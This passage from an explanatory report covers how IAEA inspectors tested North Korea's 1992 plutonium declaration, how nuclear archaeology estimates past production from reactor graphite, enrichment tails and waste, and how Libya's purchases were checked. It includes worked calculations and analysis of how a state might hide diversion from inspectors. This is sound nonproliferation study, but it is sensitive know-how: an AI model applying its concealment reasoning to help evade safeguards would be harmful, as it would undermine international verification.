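North Korea's explanation for the isotopes was that waste from the 1970s experiment had become mixed with the waste from 1990. Mixing can lower the average, but a rough calculation shows how much old plutonium it would take. Suppose the sampled waste contained all 40 grams that North Korea said it had lost in 1990:

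plutonium-240 in the waste = 40 × 0.024 = 0.96 grams

total plutonium needed for a 2.25 percent share = 0.96 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 42.7 grams

The old waste would have had to add at least 2.7 grams of plutonium, or more if it contained any plutonium-240. But the whole experiment had separated only a few grams, and only the plutonium lost in the process would have gone into the waste. North Korea's explanation is more plausible if the sampled tank held only a small part of the 40 grams. It does not account for the glove boxes, where the share of plutonium-240 also differed from that in the declared product. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials were prepared to accept part of North Korea's account, but that the glove-box measurements could not be explained away.

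North Korea said that the Agency had failed to allow for differences in fuel exposure within the reactor. It said the pattern of control rods in the early years had reduced the neutron flux on one side of the core, so some fuel rods had received much less exposure than others. This explanation is physically plausible and might have resolved some of the discrepancies. In South Africa, the inspectors could have checked such a claim against the operating logs, but North Korea did not supply the records that would have supported it.

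### Dating the plutonium

The second contradiction concerned the number of campaigns. Reactor plutonium contains a small amount of plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into another element, americium-241. Chemical purification removes the americium. New americium then builds up at a known rate, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the purification took place:

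americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the number of years since separation and λ is the decay constant, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.0495 per year. The formula leaves out the decay of the americium itself, which is too slow to matter over a few years.

Suppose a laboratory analyses a sample in July 1992 and finds a ratio of 0.16. Then:

t = ln(1.16) ÷ 0.0495 ≈ 3.0 years

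The operators separated this plutonium in about July 1989. The ratio would have been about 0.10 if they had separated it in July 1990, and about 0.05 if they had done so in July 1991. Albright used a half-life of 13.2 years, which changes the result for the first sample to 2.8 years and moves the date by a little over two months, still within 1989.

The inspectors wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes and sent the samples for particle analysis, a method developed for inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War. It could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium. The results were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

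One objection to the dates is that the operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed plutonium and americium at different rates. The remaining material would look too old if the solvent removed more plutonium, and too young if it removed more americium. To produce dates both before and after 1990 from a single campaign, the solvent would have had to act in opposite ways in different places. The IAEA also sampled nearby areas where nobody had used solvents and found the same kind of inconsistency. Together with the mismatched isotopes, this is strong evidence that the declaration of a single campaign was false.

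### Grams or kilograms

An isotope ratio is the same in a speck of plutonium as in a kilogram from the same batch. The samples could therefore show that there had been other batches, and when, but not how large they were. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish between grams and kilograms. *Nuclear archaeology* states that the IAEA concluded that kilograms were missing, but the Agency did not go that far at the time. The laboratories had also measured only a few isotopes. A statistical method published in 2025, described in the next section, uses more of them to reconstruct past campaigns.

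The inspectors considered two scenarios. In one, North Korea had reprocessed more research reactor fuel than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of plutonium. In the other, it had removed additional fuel from the larger reactor and extracted several kilograms.

To estimate the second amount, analysts needed to know how many tonnes of fuel North Korea had removed and how much plutonium each tonne contained. The plutonium in the samples was between 2.25 and 2.5 percent plutonium-240. From this, Albright used American studies of similar reactors to estimate that each tonne of fuel contained 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium.

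The tonnage was much less certain, because it depended on intelligence about a reactor shutdown in 1989. The US Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, said publicly that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, while another American official later told Albright that it was closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with a British one of similar design and calculated that 70 days was long enough to replace between half and two-thirds of the core with one unloading machine. With two machines, North Korea might have replaced the whole core, and nobody outside the country knew how many machines it had.

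Using the midpoint of 0.285 kilograms per tonne, the calculation is:

half the core: 25 tonnes × 0.285 ≈ 7 kilograms

the whole core: 50 tonnes × 0.285 ≈ 14 kilograms

Albright assumed that the plant would have recovered 90 percent of this, which gives his published range of 6 to 13 kilograms.

| Assumption | Fuel reprocessed | Plutonium separated |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea: damaged rods only | about 0.45 tonnes, or 70 rods | about 0.09 kg |
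| IAEA scenario: extra research reactor fuel | no figure | a few tens of grams more, at most |
| Albright: half the core removed in 1989 | 25 tonnes | about 6 kg |
| Albright: the whole core removed in 1989 | 50 tonnes | about 13 kg |

The top of the range requires the reactor to have produced 55 percent of its maximum output between 1986 and 1989. That seems high, because an American official said it had run poorly for its first year and a half. Albright himself warned that such estimates might be too large, since nobody wanted to be caught underestimating the stock. Aspin said North Korea might have had enough for one bomb, or "a bomb and a half at the outside".

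Finding the missing waste and measuring its volume, even roughly, could have narrowed this range considerably. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram. By that ratio, 6 to 13 kilograms would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, and 50 grams only about 10.

### The building with a buried storey

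After Blix's visit in May 1992, North Korea invited IAEA officials to see any site they wished, including sites not in the initial report. In September the officials used the invitation to visit two places at Yongbyon. They concluded that the first had nothing to do with nuclear work. The second was a building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside.

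The United States then gave the Agency satellite photographs taken over several years. Early pictures showed that the building had two storeys, and that trenches that looked suitable for pipes ran to it from the reprocessing plant. In later pictures, earth covered the lower storey. As at Vastrap in South Africa, inspectors had been inside a building without seeing the part that mattered, but this time the Agency had pictures of the building's construction.

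Other photographs showed an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a layout typical of waste stores for Soviet-supplied research reactors. The inspectors knew a very similar one near Baghdad. North Korea had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. The waste store it had declared was nearby and, according to Albright, new and hardly used. Blix said that North Korea covered the site in autumn 1992, after inspections had begun, but an American official told Albright that it had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began.

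The Agency first asked for an informal visit, which Blix thought the North Koreans would find easier to accept. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, their minister of atomic energy replied that it would not be "normal" to take samples on such a visit, but he did not refuse outright. By January 1993 his government was refusing, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had no right to use information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not ignore relevant evidence. It said that it had no interest in military matters, but that calling a site military could not exempt it from inspection if there was reason to think it held nuclear waste.

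On 9 February the Agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites, saying that North Korea's information and explanations were inadequate. A state that receives such a request must consult with the Agency at once, but inspectors need its agreement to visit additional locations. If it refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent. The Board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force entry. The Agency had never before tried to use its special inspection power at an undeclared site.

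The Board met behind closed doors, saw the photographs, and on 25 February called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its statement, it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and argued that if it opened one military site, the Americans would demand another the next day. It also objected to a joint American and South Korean military exercise then under way.

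On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal of access, so it did not first have to prove how much plutonium was missing. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply with the agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, but did not open the two sites.

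### The core as a record of its own past

The fuel in the reactor was another possible source of evidence for the inspectors. North Korea maintained that, apart from the damaged rods, the core still held its original load from 1986. If North Korea had secretly replaced much of the fuel in 1989, the new rods would have had about five years of exposure instead of eight.

These histories could not be told apart by the total amount of plutonium in the core. Albright's central estimate in 1994 was 25 kilograms, plus or minus 8. On his assumptions, 25 kilograms corresponds to about 1,200 days at full power. The reactor could plausibly have reached that total by running at about 40 percent of capacity since 1986 or about 65 percent since 1989.

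The IAEA therefore wanted to select a few hundred rods from particular places in the core. Rods in the centre receive several times as much exposure as those near the edge, so a lightly exposed rod might have spent eight years at the edge or a shorter time further in. An inspector could not tell which without knowing the rod's position.

On 7 May 1994 North Korea began to unload the fuel without allowing the Agency to make these checks. It let inspectors watch the later stages but not choose rods for measurement. It had told them that the work would take two months, but it used a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, worked around the clock, and removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. North Korea offered to let the inspectors sample rods from the storage pond afterwards. The inspectors refused because nobody could tell where in the core a given rod had been.

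On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and by 21 June the core was empty. Inspectors could still count the rods, but they could no longer tell which position in the core each one had come from. On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was preventing the Agency from establishing whether material from the reactor "had been diverted in past years", and suspended most technical assistance. North Korea left the Agency three days later.

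### The Agreed Framework postpones the question

The crisis eased after former US President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994. On 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually dismantle them. In return, an international consortium would build it two modern power reactors.

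The agreement let North Korea put off IAEA verification of its initial report until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Fischer notes that people at the time expected a delay of at least five to seven years. In his reading, the United States decided that it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium but not continued production. This is understandable given the quantities involved. At most about 13 kilograms were in dispute, whereas the unloaded fuel contained about 25, and by Albright's estimate the larger reactor under construction at Yongbyon could have made 40 to 53 kilograms a year.

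The delay would have done less harm if North Korea had preserved the evidence. The IAEA raised this repeatedly, but *Implementation of the agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (Blix, 1996) reported no progress on preserving the information needed to check the declaration. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon throughout the freeze, but according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), North Korea would not let them take samples at the frozen facilities or make certain other measurements. They could confirm that the plants were not running but could not investigate their past operation.

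In September 2000 the Agency calculated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report. The reactor components were due in mid-2005, so verification had to begin by mid-2002. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea would not discuss the programme of work, and that 17 rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the main issues. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. That December North Korea ended the freeze, broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

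Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but this time the arrangement did not cover nuclear material accounting at all. They left again in April 2009 and have not returned. The legal basis for a new investigation is also uncertain. Carlson (2020) argues in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that the safeguards agreement lapsed when North Korea withdrew from the treaty. The IAEA's Director General told the Board in 2003 that the Agency's responsibilities would remain unclear until the treaty's members settled North Korea's status.

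In the meantime, North Korea has made more plutonium and tested nuclear weapons. *Nuclear archaeology* cites a 2021 estimate by the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker of 25 to 48 kilograms of available plutonium. The 23-kilogram spread in that estimate is larger than even the highest estimate of the plutonium missing in 1992. A future declaration would have to account for those early campaigns and decades of later production.

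### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that inspectors could miss an entire undeclared programme. In North Korea they found signs of undeclared plutonium, but could not get to the places where they might have measured it. Fischer counts it as a success that the laboratory methods worked, that the Board accepted a member state's satellite pictures as evidence, and that the Board confirmed the right to special inspections within days of receiving Blix's report. But he also calls the special inspection procedure "very confrontational", since the Agency has to tell a state that its explanations are inadequate before it can ask for access.

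Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, inspectors may ask to see any place on a nuclear site to confirm that it contains no undeclared material, without first showing that something is wrong with the state's account. Such a visit could cover a place like the half-buried building at Yongbyon. The protocol also lets the Agency choose locations elsewhere for environmental sampling. A state can still turn the inspectors away, but it would be refusing a routine visit rather than responding to an accusation.

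The protocol binds only the states that accept it, and North Korea never has. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counts 134 states, excluding Iran, that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in 2022. The IAEA drew its broader conclusion for 74 of them and was still assessing whether the other 60 had anything undeclared. Another 46 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol.

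## Measuring past production from what facilities leave behind

The investigations in South Africa and North Korea both left doubt about how much material each country had made. Nuclear archaeology aims to quantify that uncertainty by estimating past production from physical traces and records at the facilities. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, gave both countries as examples of the problem and proposed two methods. One uses the changes that neutrons cause in the permanent parts of a reactor, and the other uses a rare isotope in the tails of an enrichment plant. Researchers have since turned the reactor method into a working technique and begun to develop another method that uses reprocessing waste.

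### Neutron exposure in reactor graphite

In a production reactor, each fission of a uranium-235 atom releases about 2.4 neutrons. On average, one of them causes another fission and about one turns uranium-238 into plutonium. The reactor therefore produces roughly a gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day.

A few neutrons end up elsewhere, for example in the graphite blocks that many reactors use to slow the neutrons down. Operators change the fuel regularly, but the blocks normally stay in place for as long as the reactor exists. They contain traces of other elements, and an impurity atom that captures a neutron usually becomes a heavier isotope. At low exposures the relation is simple:

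changed atoms ÷ original atoms ≈ σ × Φ

Here Φ is the fluence, the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre over the reactor's life, and σ is the cross-section, a measure of how readily the atom captures a neutron. For calcium-40, which turns into calcium-41, σ is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. If a laboratory finds 41 atoms of calcium-41 for every 10,000 of calcium-40, then:

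Φ ≈ 0.0041 ÷ (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴) = 10²² neutrons per square centimetre

Fetter estimates that a production reactor running at half capacity for 40 years would reach one to ten times this level. Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points, fit the results to a computer model of the core, and use the total neutron exposure to calculate how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

The isotope measured needs a half-life of at least 100 years, so that the amount does not depend on when the reactor ran. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 to carbon-14, because carbon-14 in graphite comes from nitrogen as well as from carbon-13. Eight parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 in the graphite, and the nitrogen content changes over the reactor's life.

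He expected an accuracy of about 10 percent. The isotope measurements are accurate to within a few percent, and most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the reactor's design and operating history, which inspectors have to learn from the state. The 10 percent figure assumes that the state's records are complete and genuine. The method also cannot distinguish plutonium production from tritium production, because neutrons absorbed in lithium to make tritium count towards the same total exposure. This is mainly a problem with heavy-water reactors, in which the United States made both.

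### A blind test in Wales

PNNL developed Fetter's idea into the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method, which compares isotopes of the same impurity element. It can use stable isotopes, so the evidence does not decay. Between 1995 and 1997 the laboratory tested the method on a reactor at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station being closed in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes the test. The team took 90 graphite samples, at a cost of £90,500, and relied mainly on titanium. The operator supplied the reactor's design, operating conditions and fuel history but withheld its plutonium figures.

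The team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a calculated standard error of 5.2 percent. That error is 189 kilograms, or about 24 significant quantities. The operator's records gave a figure within 0.3 percent of the estimate, but this agreement is much less informative than the standard error because a single estimate can be close by luck. The team also needed a special statistical correction because the graphite contained so little titanium, and the operator had supplied an honest history, which an inspector in a disputed case could not take for granted.

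However, inspectors can still make a useful estimate from a poor operating history. Wood and colleagues compare two calculations for a production reactor. When inspectors know the graphite temperature only to within 400 degrees and have similarly vague information about the fuel, the error is about 6.5 percent. When they know the temperature to within 40 degrees and the fuel more precisely, the error falls to about 2.6 percent. A state that falsified its operating conditions within believable limits would therefore shift the estimate by a few percent, but could not hide half of its production.

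Damage to the graphite is more serious. Russian operators replaced the graphite sleeves around their fuel channels, so a sample from a sleeve would show only part of the reactor's exposure. In some accidents, cooling water leaked into the core and may have brought in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the exposure look too low. If workers dismantle the core without recording where each block came from, inspectors can still measure the blocks but can't easily calculate a total for the whole reactor.

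PNNL later tried the approach on other types of reactor, including research reactors in Michigan and Georgia, using metal parts instead of graphite. In their review *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014) claim errors below 2 percent for graphite reactors with well-known histories. At that time no government had formally used the method to verify a declaration.

The graphite core of the reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea stayed in place when the fuel was unloaded in 1994. Subtracting the plutonium in that fuel from an estimate of the reactor's total plutonium output up to then would have given the amount removed earlier. If the total was about 35 kilograms, a 5 percent error would have been less than 2 kilograms, which is small enough to distinguish North Korea's figure of 90 grams from Albright's estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, provided that inspectors could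 also measure the unloaded fuel well. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) reports that experts would not say how precise the conventional methods devised for North Korea would have been.

The same measurement would be less conclusive today, because the graphite gives only a lifetime total and the reactor has since made several more cores' worth of plutonium. On a total of about 80 kilograms, a standard error of 5 percent is 4 kilograms, so the lower end of Albright's range would be only one and a half standard errors.

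### What uranium-234 shows about enrichment

Inspectors of an enrichment plant have no equivalent of the graphite, but they can measure the trace of uranium-234 in the tails. This isotope is lighter than uranium-235, so the plant separates it from uranium-238 more strongly. A plant that makes highly enriched product passes the uranium through more stages and removes slightly more uranium-234 from the tails. Tails with the same share of uranium-235 can therefore contain different amounts of uranium-234, depending on what the plant was making.

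Fetter proposed this test in 1993. In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, Sharp (2013) modelled how well it would work. Inspectors who know the composition of the feed can measure both isotopes in the tails and then calculate the enrichment of the product. The table gives Fetter's calculated uranium-234 concentrations for tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235. The last column follows from the balance of feed, product and tails.

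| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Product per tonne of tails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 7.02 | 155 kg |
| 20 percent | 6.52 | 26 kg |
| 40 percent | 6.45 | 13 kg |
| 90 percent | 6.405 | 5.7 kg |

The tails contain about 9 percent less uranium-234 when a plant makes weapon-grade uranium enriched to 90 percent than when it makes reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, a difference that a good laboratory can detect easily. Between 20 and 90 percent enrichment, the uranium-234 in the tails falls by less than 2 percent, while product per tonne of tails falls by more than three-quarters, so a small error in measuring uranium-234 causes a large error in the estimated quantity of HEU. Sharp calculates that if the tails measurements are accurate to 0.1 percent, inspectors can work out the ratio of product to tails to within 1 percent for product enriched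 to 4 percent, but only to within 13 percent for product enriched to 90 percent. The test is good at showing that a plant made HEU when the state declared only reactor fuel, but much less reliable for estimating how much HEU it made.

Natural variation in the feed makes the test harder. Water can carry off some of the intermediate decay products in uranium ore, so the share of uranium-234 differs from mine to mine. Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails in which the inspector had to guess the composition of the feed and tell whether the product was enriched to 4 percent or 93 percent. If the uranium-234 share varied only between 51 and 54 parts per million, as one set of measurements suggested, the inspector never confused the two. With the wider official range of 50 to 59, the inspector was wrong for about a quarter of the possible feeds. A sample of the original ore or of the declared product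 could narrow the range.

For South Africa, an error of 13 percent on some 700 kilograms of uranium-235 would have been about 90 kilograms. That is much smaller than the 526-kilogram margin the AEC had published, but still more than three significant quantities. The model also describes a simpler plant than South Africa's, with well-mixed tails and a different enrichment process. The layers in the South African cylinders would have made uranium-234 as hard to sample as uranium-235.

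Other methods use the plant itself. Gaseous diffusion plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, contain large amounts of deposited uranium particles. *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014) evaluates these deposits as evidence of past production. PNNL has studied the thin corrosion layer that uranium gas forms on centrifuge parts. Its researchers exposed a sample to two batches of uranium with different compositions and could tell them apart by their depth in the layer. By 2014 neither approach had produced an HEU estimate comparable to the plutonium estimate at Trawsfynydd.

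### Yongbyon's waste in simulation

Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, asked what a fuller analysis than the 1992 one could reveal about past production from a tank of mixed waste from several campaigns. They had no real waste, so they simulated its composition and tested whether their method could recover the production history used in the simulation.

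The method estimates the burnup and cooling time of each load of fuel. Burnup is the heat that each kilogram of fuel produced, which largely determines how much plutonium the fuel contains. Cooling time is the number of years since the fuel left the reactor. Both affect the mix of isotopes in the waste. The researchers used eight isotope ratios, in barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium, and assumed an error of 5 percent in each.

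Bayesian inference then combines these measurements with what the inspectors believed beforehand, known as the prior:

probability of a history, given the waste ∝ probability of the waste, given that history × prior probability of the history

Jung and colleagues simulated two histories. In one, the first core stayed in the reactor until 1994, and the tank contained waste from five cores. In the other, North Korea secretly replaced the whole core in 1989, and the tank contained waste from six. They tried three sets of priors for the five-core history.

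The analysis added little when the priors were realistic, based on known operating periods and published burnup estimates. Those priors were already so narrow that the results for most cores were just as spread out. With much wider priors, the method found the correct burnup for all five cores. The third set of priors was deliberately wrong, with burnup ranges entirely above the true values. The results clustered at the bottom of those ranges, which would have shown an inspector that the assumed history was false and that the true burnup was lower. The method could not recover the cooling times in any of the three cases, so it would not have dated a secret campaign the way the americium measurements did in 1992.

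The researchers then fitted both a five-core and a six-core model to the waste data from each history. They left out one isotope ratio at a time and checked how well each model predicted it. In both cases, the model with the right number of cores predicted the omitted ratios more accurately. This is the most useful result for studying North Korea, because the dispute over the 1989 shutdown is about the number of cores.

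The analysis did little to narrow the estimate of total plutonium. Before it, the estimate for the reactor's whole life was 81 kilograms, plus or minus 3. Afterwards, it was 79 plus or minus 2 for the five-core history and 83 plus or minus 3 for the six-core history. The true totals lay within those ranges.

The simulated case was also simpler than the real one. The study considers only full cores, completely reprocessed, with all the waste in a single tank, but North Korea may have replaced only half the core in 1989. The reactor model treats every fuel channel as the same, whereas North Korea attributed some of the 1992 discrepancies to uneven exposure across the core. Low burnup is also a problem, because the team's earlier work, in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024), did not always succeed at burnups of up to 3 megawatt-days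 per kilogram, and all the North Korean fuel is thought to be below 1. The researchers chose new isotope ratios to address this, but say the method still needs a test on real waste from a reactor with a known history.

### Testing records against physical evidence

Investigators can also reconstruct production from documents, as they did in South Africa, by checking whether papers that different people wrote for different purposes are consistent with a single history. Even an incomplete set of documents can help. As Wood and colleagues understood it in 2002, the only comprehensive account of Russia's plutonium was in the financial records of transfers from the atomic energy ministry to the defence ministry.

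Documents that agree may still be false. Fetter thought that a group with close knowledge of a plant could invent a consistent history for it. Tests of paper and ink, like those on the South African records, don't work on computer files, which someone could alter without leaving a trace. Fetter gives the example of a state that made HEU but declares that it made reactor fuel, in an amount that would have needed the same feed and enrichment work. The feed records and electricity bills would be genuine, and only the declared product would be false. The uranium-234 in the tails would reveal the deception.

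The state could respond by hiding the tails. Sharp considers a plant about the size of South Africa's that has secretly spent one year making HEU for a weapon, which would leave about 30 tonnes of tails to hide. But inspectors can date the remaining tails from the decay products that have built up in them since they left the plant, and would notice the missing year. If the state said that the plant had been shut, it would also have to falsify that year's electricity and feed records, and staff would have to give the same story in interviews. If it said that the plant had made reactor fuel, it would have to explain why several tonnes of fuel were missing. Inspectors can therefore use the physical evidence to decide which year's documents and witnesses to examine, even if it doesn't directly reveal the secret production.

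A patient state could do better by taking a little HEU each year and hiding the same fraction of that year's tails, so that no year would be missing. The main limit is the plant's capacity. Sharp estimates that if inspectors know the capacity to within 10 percent, the state could divert about 5 kilograms of HEU a year without altering the operating records. Over seven years that would be 35 kilograms, which at 90 percent enrichment contains more than 31 kilograms of uranium-235, above one significant quantity.

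### Governments that audit themselves

The United States and Britain have reconstructed their own plutonium production. They had full access to their sites and staff and no inspector to deceive, so their results give an idea of the best an outsider could hope for.

The American shortfall of 2.4 tonnes follows from figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012):

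received 111.7 − removed 14.0 + adjustment 0.1 = 97.8 expected

97.8 expected − 95.4 in stock = 2.4 missing

The adjustment covers classified transactions and rounding. The shortfall is 2.1 percent of receipts. It was 2.8 tonnes in 1994 and fell because workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while clearing out the old Rocky Flats and Hanford sites. The department thinks much of the rest went into waste that earlier staff had underestimated. It attributes 0.8 tonnes to shipments from Rocky Flats to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s.

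The department published the estimate of 3.4 tonnes of plutonium lost to waste, but the 12.7-tonne figure is a preliminary estimate by an outside researcher, Alvarez (2010), in *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*. The official figure for discards rose only to 7.8 tonnes, entirely because the department threw away material it had originally set aside for recovery. A separate official estimate, of the plutonium actually in the waste, rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. About 4.4 tonnes of that increase was also new waste, but over a tonne came from better estimates of old waste. The estimate for the solid waste that Rocky Flats produced before 1970 more than quadrupled.

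Britain's audit had the opposite result. The UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* covers the site that made the country's warheads. According to the records, the site acquired 16.83 tonnes of plutonium up to March 1999 and sent out 13.61, which should have left 3.22. It held 3.51 tonnes, an excess of 0.29 tonnes or 1.7 percent of acquisitions. The auditors no longer had the original documents for early transfers from Sellafield, the main supplier, so they used annual accounts instead. For 0.37 tonnes of the acquisitions, the records did not name the sender. The audit did not trace the plutonium back to the reactors because the surviving reprocessing records were not detailed enough.

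The 0.29-tonne excess is no more reassuring than a shortage, because accounts that can be wrong by that much could also miss a real loss of similar size. Modern plants have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* reports 38 kilograms less plutonium at Sellafield than expected, and attributes such differences mainly to measurement uncertainty.

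### Size and age

Most of these errors are percentages, so they grow with the size of the programme. A 2 percent error is 1.6 kilograms on the roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium that the Yongbyon reactor has made, and about 14 kilograms on South Africa's uranium-235. Both are below one significant quantity. On the American plutonium, it is more than 2 tonnes. Better graphite measurements cannot eliminate the error, because operators lose a varying share of the plutonium in reprocessing. Wood and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at 1 to 2 percent of production and regard it as extremely difficult to reduce.

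Errors in the estimates for individual reactors partly cancel in the total if they are independent. In their 2014 review, Wood and colleagues estimate how accurately graphite sampling could measure the total plutonium production of all 13 Russian production reactors, which made about 145 tonnes. They assume an error of 3.2 percent for each reactor, including reprocessing losses. If the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 1.5 tonnes. If every reactor has the same error in the same direction, the total is uncertain by 4.7 tonnes. The actual uncertainty probably lies between these figures, because the reactors have similar designs and the laboratories would use the same methods on all of them.

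The figures are least certain for the earliest years, which means before 1970 in the American report and before the mid-1960s in the British one. Measurements from those years were poorer, and fewer documents survive. Some physical evidence has also disappeared. To extract more uranium-235, American operators re-fed their enrichment plants with more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah, one of the three large plants, and manufacturers used other tails for ammunition. The United States has also built plants to convert the remaining tails to a more stable chemical form, and the conversion is likely to remove the decay products that inspectors would need to date them.

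A state can dispose of plutonium without reducing the uncertainty about how much it once made. Outside researchers estimate that Russia has 128 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, plus or minus 8. If Russia verifiably disposed of 120 tonnes, it could have anywhere from 0 to 16 tonnes left. Wood and colleagues calculated that, in a programme of complete disarmament by 2050, the date at which Russia ran out of plutonium for weapons would be uncertain by more than a decade on present knowledge. They calculated that graphite measurements at all its production reactors would cut this to about three years.

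## Libya: a disclosed programme checked against its suppliers

Nuclear archaeology was of little use in Libya, which had no production reactor or working enrichment plant to sample. Libya had made almost no weapon material of its own. For more than 20 years it had bought uranium, equipment and technical drawings abroad, mostly in secret, so the IAEA's inspectors had to reconstruct its purchases. South Africa had refused to name its uranium suppliers, but in Libya's case inspectors could ask many of the manufacturers and middlemen what they had sold and compare the answers with what Libya said it had bought.

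Libya's safeguards agreement had been in force since July 1980. Its declared programme at the time consisted of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and a small critical assembly at Tajura, near Tripoli. On 19 December 2003 the government announced that it was giving up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page "time line" of nuclear work that it had never reported, and agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol were already in force.

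### What Libya admitted

Libya admitted, in the timeline and in later statements, that in 1985, 2000 and 2001 it had imported uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas. It had also imported other uranium compounds. At Tajura its scientists had converted small batches of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, into other compounds and metal. Between 1984 and 1990 they had irradiated several dozen gram-sized uranium targets in the reactor, and they had separated a little plutonium from two of them.

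The larger purchases were for enrichment. Libya had bought a modular uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company. It had also received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and most of the parts for 200 more, and had ordered 10,000 of the more advanced L-2. The centrifuges came through the secret supply network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

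On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board found that Libya had been in non-compliance. It reported the case to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", which was lenient treatment for a state that had disclosed its own programme.

Libya let inspectors go wherever they asked, but it often had no documents to support its account. In its May 2004 progress report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, the IAEA said it could not fully verify the account without investigating the foreign suppliers and intermediaries.

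### Drums, crates and particles

The yellowcake was the easiest item to check. Libya said it had imported 2,263 tonnes between 1978 and 1981, in 6,367 drums containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium. The two producers' documents confirmed the total. Libya spent months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them, and in July 2004 the inspectors counted 6,367. According to the IAEA's August 2004 report, they measured 160 randomly chosen drums with instruments and weighed and sampled another 23.

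A sample of 160 is small but informative. If 2 percent of the drums, about 127, had contained something other than natural uranium, the chance of missing all of them would have been:

0.98¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.04

The inspectors would therefore have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The sample could not have shown whether Libya had bought more yellowcake and stored it elsewhere, so the inspectors needed the producers' documents to check that.

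The centrifuge order was more complicated because the network had divided the work among many companies. In its closing report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the IAEA listed 13 countries from which equipment had come. Libya said that L-2 parts had begun to arrive in December 2002 and that it had not assembled any. Inspectors found the parts in unopened boxes and found no rotors, which a centrifuge needs to work. Several governments helped confirm that the network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for 10,000 machines. Payment records, shipping papers and interviews with network members also supported Libya's account.

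One delivery arrived after the disclosure. In October 2003, another country's authorities seized a cargo ship, the *BBC China*, but overlooked a container of L-2 parts on board. The container reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it to the IAEA.

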